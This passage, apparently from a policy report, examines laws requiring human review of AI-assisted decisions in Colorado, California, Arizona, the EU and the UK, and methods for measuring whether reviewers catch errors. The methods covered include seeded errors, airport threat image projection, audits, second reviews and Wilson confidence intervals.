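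The strength of a corroboration requirement depends on what counts as corroboration. Amazon measured how long each worker's scanner sat idle at a Baltimore warehouse, and said that supervisors could override the resulting warnings. A reviewer who compares such a warning with the scanner log will find that the numbers match, but she won't learn whether the worker had stopped to help an injured colleague. Law firms list personnel records among the acceptable sources, but those may contain earlier warnings from the same system. Witness interviews, also on the list, would be a more independent check.

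Arizona's HB 2175 is stricter about who must do the review. Before a health insurer denies a claim or a request for prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the case individually, using independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on another source's recommendation. The requirement to review cases individually seems aimed at batch denials like those at Cigna. But the law sets no minimum time, so a regulator who suspected a one-second review would still have to argue about what independent judgement requires.

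### Who has to prove it?

Colorado's Act applies only when an AI output "materially influences" an important decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, the state presumes that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person has this influence if the company reviewed it before or during the decision. For example, the presumption applies when a recruiter sees an applicant's AI score before deciding.

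The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority, expertise and reasonably necessary time to do so. One of the rules' examples is a hiring manager who sees each candidate's score but also reads work samples and interviews everyone. The presumption still applies, but the company can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, which it could not do if she had simply hired the candidate with the highest score.

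The presumption determines only whether Colorado's Act applies, not whether the company treated anyone unfairly. A company that rebuts it by proving that real review took place before the decision does not owe the applicant the Act's notices or a later human review.

The earlier August draft, described in Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, was narrower because the output also had to match the final outcome. The October draft kept that condition. Crenshaw (2026) objected to it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He argued that the condition treats correlation as causation and penalises accuracy, since a careful reviewer will often reach the same answer as a good system.

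He is right about the correlation. If a system and a reviewer each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree 82% of the time even if she never sees its answers. The adopted wording that Staney quotes no longer requires her decision to match the output, which broadens the presumption because any score she sees can now trigger it. Under that wording, a decision that contradicts the output counts as evidence for the company. An accurate system will seldom give a reviewer good reason to disagree, so most companies will need records of how she reached her decision.

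The broad presumption is still defensible because the company controls the review screen, the workload and the records, and a rejected applicant can see none of them. If she had to prove that the recruiter merely followed the score, she would almost always fail. The burden falls partly on careful companies, which have to document reviews that were already sound.

Thompson Coburn's *California's ADMT Rules Under the CCPA* lists three conditions for human involvement under the state's privacy rules: the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A business that meets these conditions is not using the technology to replace human decision-making, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Colorado has no such general exemption for decisions that a person reviews, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's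 *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out.

SB 947 has a different weakness, which is that its duty to corroborate applies only when the employer relies "primarily" on the system. This gives employers a reason to describe the score as one factor among several. Workers cannot sue under the law. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor enforces it, and would presumably have to show that the reliance was primary. Penalties are up to $500 per violation.

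Colorado's rules are not yet secure. They become final 20 days after publication, and the AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If xAI files a motion against the new rules, a court order bars the state from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the ruling on that motion.

### Which cases have to reach a reviewer?

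A competent reviewer stops no errors in cases she never sees. The laws are less consistent about the route to her than about her qualifications:

| Law | Applies from | Cases a person must review | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No general rule for individual outputs | While the system is in use |
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Significant decisions, with exceptions | Before the decision, or on request under some exceptions |
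| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | February 2026 | Significant automated decisions, on request | After the decision, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Adverse decisions that AI influenced, on request | After the decision |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal based primarily on AI | Before the employer acts |
| Arizona HB 2175 | 1 July 2026 | Denials based on medical necessity | Before the denial |

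The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. For other high-risk systems, the organisation has to work out which outputs a person needs to check.

Yorke analysed 19 documents from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, including laws, guidance and policies, to see how they deal with that choice. Both sets call for competent reviewers and meaningful intervention. Some UK guidance describes sending uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers, and the government's testing framework recommends testing the triggers that pass a case to a person. But the documents do not consistently explain how an organisation should test its whole review route or report the results.

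This matters because Yorke's experiment found that the same threshold can flag almost no outputs or a large share of them. Organisations at both extremes could truthfully say that trained people review uncertain outputs. Her analysis covers what the documents require, not what public bodies do, and she checked the AI-assisted coding by herself. She also excluded the national guidance of EU member states, which may be more specific.

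Colorado's Act exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. That makes sense for software that forwards every application to the right department. The exemption is riskier when the software decides which applications a person reads closely, because a routing error can then decide the outcome just as a bad score can.

The adopted rules appear to cover some of these cases. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) reports that an output may count as material influence if it filters or narrows the information the decision-maker considers. In the firm's example, an employer receives several hundred applications, an AI tool ranks them, and the manager interviews mainly the people at the top. Even excellent interviews don't help a qualified applicant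 ranked 200th. The line between "routing" and "narrowing" will probably cause disputes, since sending one file to a person and leaving another in the queue does both.

### Why wrong approvals go unreviewed

The rules in Colorado and Arizona, and California's SB 947, require review only when the outcome is bad for the person concerned. If an AI system wrongly approves a claim, none of them requires anyone to review it.

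Suppose an insurer's system approves 800 of 1,000 claims and proposes to deny 200. Forty of the approvals and 30 of the denials are wrong. If a person reviews every denial, as Arizona requires for medical necessity, 30 of the 70 errors reach a reviewer, which is an error coverage of 43%. If review happens only on request, as in Colorado, and one in five people who were wrongly denied asks for it, only 6 errors reach a reviewer and coverage drops to 9%.

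The result looks better when measured by harm. If a wrongful denial is ten times as harmful as a wrongful approval, wrongful denials account for 88% of the harm. Reviewing every denial before it takes effect is then a sensible use of doctors' limited time. Review on request reaches only 18% of the harm, and by then the patient may have gone without treatment.

A rule that requires review only of adverse decisions is therefore reasonable when a wrong approval mainly costs the organisation money and another process checks for it, as SNAP's monthly audits do for food benefits. Without such a check, the organisation cannot learn how many approvals are wrong. A lender that reviews only refusals, for example, gets no early warning that its system has started approving loans people can't repay.

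The restriction makes little sense when the favourable answer is the dangerous one. In breast screening, the worst error is giving the all-clear to a woman who has cancer, and a review of positive results alone would miss every such case. Similarly, when an unsafe care home is granted a licence, the applicant benefits but the residents bear the risk.

A rule limited to adverse decisions would also exclude the wrong letter in the invented rent case, and a lawyer might argue that the letter was advice, not a decision. Even if the letter counted as an adverse decision, Colorado's Act would not help the woman. The Act covers decisions about public benefits, but the Department of Law reads it as not applying to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

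Hiring complicates the distinction, because giving a job to the wrong person means rejecting a better candidate. A review of that rejection can also expose the wrong approval, but it may come too late to change who got the job.

### Flexible duties or measurable ones?

Crenshaw wants Colorado to regulate the review process less closely. He argues that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the rules add too much. But the Act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. His complaint about cost is stronger. He says the Department had published no quantitative analysis of what compliance would cost businesses.

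SIFMA (2026), a financial-industry association, asked for rules that let a company use one central system for intake, routing and review instead of a separate channel for each product. A central system could help a bank share scarce specialists, but the bank should still test card disputes and mortgage refusals separately and set a threshold for each.

The best argument for flexibility is that no single number fits every task. A legal minimum of 15 minutes would be too long for a simple refund and far too short for an asylum file. A required override rate would push reviewers to reject correct answers. Yorke draws on research into regulation that lets organisations design their own controls, and notes that knowledge of the task can justify this discretion. As an example of a number that doesn't suit every task, she cites the UK testing framework's illustrative threshold, which requires more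 than 80% of sampled outputs to be acceptable. Nearly one unacceptable output in five might be tolerable for draft meeting notes, but not for benefit refusals.

However, a vague duty lets an organisation decide what counts as good review after something has gone wrong, because a manager can call almost any process "appropriate" if nobody set a target beforehand. Some facts matter whatever the task, such as whether a person saw the case before the decision took effect, which evidence she opened and whether she could change the result. The law can require records of these without setting how long a review should take.

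For the rest, regulators can let the organisation choose its measure but require it to commit to one in advance. The ICO asks organisations to document their sampling method, target accuracy and tolerance for error. Yorke proposes a short record that also states the review rule, the version of the system tested, any cases left out of the test and the results that would trigger action. She has not tested whether such a record improves decisions. A badly chosen target could still make a weak review look respectable, but an outsider could at least see the target and challenge it.

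In Colorado, a company can decline a request for human review if the review would not be commercially reasonable, given the possible harm, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the company then has to support its refusal with specific evidence, so merely saying that review is expensive is not enough.

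The burden of proof is especially important where the regulator has few staff. Colorado set aside $46,190 to implement the Act in its first budget year, assuming that its Department of Law would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation. With so little extra staff time, the state could investigate very few reviews from scratch, so it will depend heavily on the records companies keep.

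## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

Companies' records for regulators usually give the reviewer's name, the decision and the time. Timestamps can expose the worst reviews, such as Cigna's 1.2-second denials. But a gap of ten minutes between opening a case and approving it proves little, because the reviewer may have spent most of that time on something else. Approval rates are just as ambiguous as evidence of whether reviewers examined the cases.

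### What a 97% approval rate means

Suppose reviewers approve 97% of outputs and override the other 3%. If 3% of the outputs were wrong, the reviewers may have stopped every error. If 10% were wrong, they let through at least 70% of the errors, even if every override was justified. In general:

**share of reviewed errors overridden ≤ override rate ÷ error rate**

An organisation has to measure the AI's error rate independently of the review. For example, an auditor could judge a random sample of the AI's original drafts without seeing the reviewers' decisions. If the organisation uses the reviewers' override rate as the error rate instead, it will always conclude that they caught every error.

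Even if the two rates are equal, the reviewers may be overriding the wrong outputs. In this invented example, both rates are 5%:

| | Overridden | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Right outputs | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewers stopped only 40% of the errors. If each of the 30 unjustified overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one, 60 wrong outputs went out, compared with 50 without review. The auditor therefore has to check a sample of overrides as well as approvals.

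Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That conclusion is fair only after enough cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong, there is a 55% chance that a reviewer's first 60 outputs contain no errors. The chance falls to 5% after 300 outputs, and a lack of overrides then needs an explanation, which may be pressure from above, as in the Polish employment offices.

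### Auditing what nobody reviewed

To estimate error coverage, an organisation needs one random sample of the outputs that went to review and another of those that did not. Suppose an office sends 2,000 of its 10,000 outputs to review, and auditors check some of each group as the AI produced them:

| | Outputs | Audited | Wrong in the sample | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 2,000 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 300 |
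| Released without review | 8,000 | 400 | 8 (2%) | 160 |

Error coverage is about 300 ÷ 460, or 65%. But the estimate for the released outputs is based on only eight errors. The true error rate among those outputs could plausibly be from 1.0% to 3.9%, so coverage could be between 49% and 79% even if the figure of 300 is exact.

Auditors miss errors too, especially if they see only the file the reviewer saw. Some audits should therefore collect new information, as the SNAP audits do.

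An organisation can also easily achieve high coverage by reviewing nearly everything. Among the routing rules that Yu and colleagues compared on their river data, the rule with the highest coverage sent 93.2% of the system's errors to review, but it also sent about three-quarters of all days. It cost 1.24 units a day, while having a perfect reviewer check every day would cost 1.00. The published figures imply that the rule missed only about six errors, but these were the high-cost ones, in which the system predicted that warm days would be cool. An organisation should therefore report coverage together with the share of outputs reviewed and the harm from the errors that review missed.

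### Planting known errors

Anthropic's tester study used seeded errors to measure the catch rate. In an office, software could alter one draft in 50, for instance by changing a date or removing an exception, and record whether the reviewer objects. The software must then block the altered draft whatever the reviewer decides, so that no client receives it. The test also needs drafts known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers reject them.

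A catch rate for seeded errors applies to real ones only if the two are similar. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can test this:

**share of the AI's own errors missed ÷ share of independently seeded errors missed**

If reviewers miss 50% of the AI's own errors and 20% of the errors that staff invented, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2.5, and the seeded catch rate of 80% overstates the catch rate for the AI's own errors by 30 percentage points. Ghanem designed the ratio to detect a checker who shares the AI's blind spots, and recommends measuring it again whenever the model changes. An organisation can take the AI's own errors from its audits and put them back into the queue. Somebody has already found these errors, though, so the test does not cover the kinds that everyone misses.

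Seeded errors should include some that benefit the organisation. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some of the AI recommendations came from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A lender that seeds only bad loans would not learn whether its reviewers catch unfair refusals.

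### Following an error to the final letter

Seeded errors are less useful for measuring the correction rate, because the software has to remove them before they reach anyone. The organisation has to take real errors that reviewers recognised and check what the client finally received. If reviewers recognised 60 wrong letters in a month and 48 of them went out corrected or not at all, the correction rate is 80%. The other 12 may have gone out uncorrected because a manager overruled the reviewer, or because the reviewer wrote her objection in a field that nobody reads.

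This count leaves out errors that reviewers noticed but did not record. An adviser whose manager forbids changes has little reason to write down that the system was wrong. An anonymous survey or a button for recording doubt without changing the decision could reveal some of these cases.

### Second reviews and appeals

In a blind second review, another person decides the case without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision, and a third person settles any disagreement. The organisation can estimate how many errors both reviewers missed from the overlap between the errors each one found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

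Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors, the second finds 30 in the same cases, and 24 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 24 of the second reviewer's 30 errors, or 80%. If she caught 80% of all the errors, there were 50, and the two reviewers together found 46 of them.

The estimate is too optimistic if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. Reviewers who learned the job from the same manual probably share blind spots too. Their lists would then overlap too much, so the office would overestimate the catch rate and underestimate the remaining errors.

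Appeals take little extra work to count, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 people are refused a benefit, 50 of them appeal and 20 win. If those 20 reversals are right, at least 2% of the refusals were wrong, but the 40% success rate is a poor guide to the 950 refusals that were not appealed. Some appeals succeed because of new evidence, so a reversal doesn't always mean the reviewer made a mistake. Appeals could fall because decisions have improved or because the appeal form has got longer. Appeals are most useful for discovering kinds of error that nobody had thought to seed.

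### Checking the conditions for good review

A low catch rate does not show why reviewers are missing errors. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective oversight, with indicators for each. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, but most of the indicators would also work in an office. The last column adds ways a poor review could still look good.

| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | How it can mislead |
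|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded errors found without AI help | The seeded errors may be too easy |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available; length of the queue | A typical time can hide rushed reviews of long files |
| Information | Audit of decision records for missing fields | A completed field may contain the wrong evidence |
| Judgement before seeing the AI's answer | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded first; rate of disagreement with the AI | Reviewers may enter a placeholder |
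| Vigilance | Catch rate for seeded errors over time; override rate compared with the AI's measured error rate | Equal rates may hide unjustified overrides |
| Independence from the team that runs the AI | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | Managers can apply pressure informally |
| Power to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills | Staff may be expecting the drill |

Ghanem argues that if competent reviewers need more time than the deadline allows, the decision does not belong in an approval queue. If it is safe enough to automate, it should be automated within preset limits, with a person able to intervene and an audit afterwards.

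### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded errors, through a system called *threat image projection*. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scans of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the software inserted it. If it did not, staff examine the bag.

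In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether airport screeners' scores on projected threat images reflect how well they find real items. They analysed 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests. A screener whose image score was one standard deviation above average had almost 50% higher odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

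The scores therefore help tell better screeners from worse ones. But screeners detected a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90% may find fewer than 90% of real threats.

Covert tests can also cover steps that projected images do not, such as searching a bag by hand. An office could submit a fictitious application containing a known trap and follow the case to the final letter, which would test routing, detection and correction together. These tests need checking too. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) found deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

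Seeding may also improve detection by making errors less rare. In the laboratory experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters that appeared on only a small share of screens. Adding screens with a known target helped them find more of the rare real targets, and feedback raised accuracy further. When students searched for two letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the added targets. If office work is similar, a team that sees only wrong dates as seeded errors may get better at finding wrong dates but no better at noticing a missing exception.

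False alarms barely changed in the first of these experiments, but they rose in other studies. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulation of breast screening in which added targets led participants to find more of the real ones. In one experiment, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants became no better at telling targets from harmless images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve searches for rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

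Evidence from working airports is more limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used image projection detected more threats than those that did not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Even an established programme can fail to collect its results. The TSA requires airport managers to check each screener's score every month and send anyone below a confidential target for retraining. It also uses the results to replace images that are too easy. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no results in the 2013 fiscal year. Image projection was off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because of software problems, and some older machines needed manual uploads. The TSA had no process for checking that every airport reported, and it did not analyse national trends. GAO later marked its recommendation on complete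 reporting as implemented.

### How many cases are enough?

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their true catch rate could easily be several points above or below 80%. A 95% interval gives a plausible range, calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Wilson's formula works reasonably well even for small samples:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

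Here p is the share caught, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96.

| Seeded errors caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 200 of 250 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

A high-stakes stream with only five seeded errors could have excellent reviewers or reviewers who miss most errors.

An audit that finds no errors can only put a likely upper limit on the error rate. If 1% of outputs were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. Auditors who find none can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked gives the approximate limit for other sample sizes. In a stream of 100,000 outputs, a rate just below 1% still allows almost 1,000 errors. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditors would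 need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors.

These calculations assume that the samples are random and that the auditors recognise every error.

### Reporting each stream separately

An overall catch rate can hide a stream where review barely works:

| | Seeded errors | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Medical denials | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 50 | 40 | 80% |

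The ten seeded errors are enough to show a serious problem with the review of medical denials, because even the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of errors caught is only 51%. Ten errors would be too few to prove that the review works.

An organisation can compare results by reviewer group to find differences between shifts, languages or levels of experience. The comparison is fair only if the groups see similar errors. Specialists may catch a smaller share of errors than generalists because they receive harder files, so both groups should get some of the same test cases. Each further division leaves fewer cases per group, so the organisation should choose groups where it would act on a difference.

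Review of rare, high-stakes outputs takes longer to measure. Suppose an office reviews ten letters a week about evictions and adds one seeded error for every 20 letters. After a year, it has 26 results. If reviewers caught 21 of the errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 62% to 91%. Until it has more results, the office should plan for a catch rate near the bottom of that range.

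The office can also have an auditor re-examine all 520 real letters, or share test cases with other offices that do the same work. Giving the same ten cases to eight reviewers produces 80 decisions, but the office learns less from them than it would from 80 different cases, because an unusually easy case is easy for all eight. The office could also run a test outside the normal queue, but reviewers who know about the test will probably look harder than usual, so the result is best treated as an upper limit on their usual performance.

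### Objections to seeded errors

Invented errors may be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, asked 83 screeners to examine 600 images from an airport's projection system, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of bags. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items, which made it easier to detect. The researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

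Nearly empty bags had a much larger effect. Excluding images of simple bags and loose items lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. In interviews for the earlier study *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners also described threats in places too easy to find for a terrorist to choose them. For an office, this suggests that planting errors in long, messy files may matter more than hiding every sign that the files were altered.

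Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detection of projected threats rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images, and the data can't separate the two. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and rotating them. If reviewers meet errors only as tests, they may also assume that a suspicious case is harmless once they learn that it is not a test.

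Seeded cases take time from real ones, and how much longer the real ones wait depends on how busy the team already is. Suppose seeding adds 3% to the workload. By the waiting-time formula from Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the average wait becomes about 17% longer for a team that was busy 80% of the time, and about 2.4 times as long for a team that was busy 95% of the time. An overloaded team could run a single test instead of seeding continuously. For example, fifty seeded drafts at six minutes each would take five hours to review.

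The most serious objection is that managers may use the scores to punish people. Suppose 20 reviewers all have a true catch rate of 80%, and each sees ten seeded errors. Two or three of them will typically catch six or fewer by chance alone, and a manager who disciplined them would be punishing them for bad luck.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Buser and colleagues calculated how many images such scores would require by measuring *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They cite a reliability of 0.7 as a minimum for a first indication, and recommend at least 0.8, ideally more than 0.9, for scores that have consequences for individuals.

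In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 images per screener, and 0.9 required 357. By the last half-year, these figures had risen to 189 and 728, probably because many screeners were detecting nearly everything, so their scores differed less. No screener saw 728 images in that half-year. Over the whole study, screeners saw an average of 345 images per half-year, or about 58 a month, so a monthly score at this airport would have been a poor basis for judging any of them.

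Most offices could not give each reviewer hundreds of seeded errors, but they can pool results to judge a team or a stream of work, and use individual scores to decide what each reviewer should practise. Punishing reviewers for missing seeded errors would also encourage them to reject anything doubtful, including correct answers that a client is waiting for.
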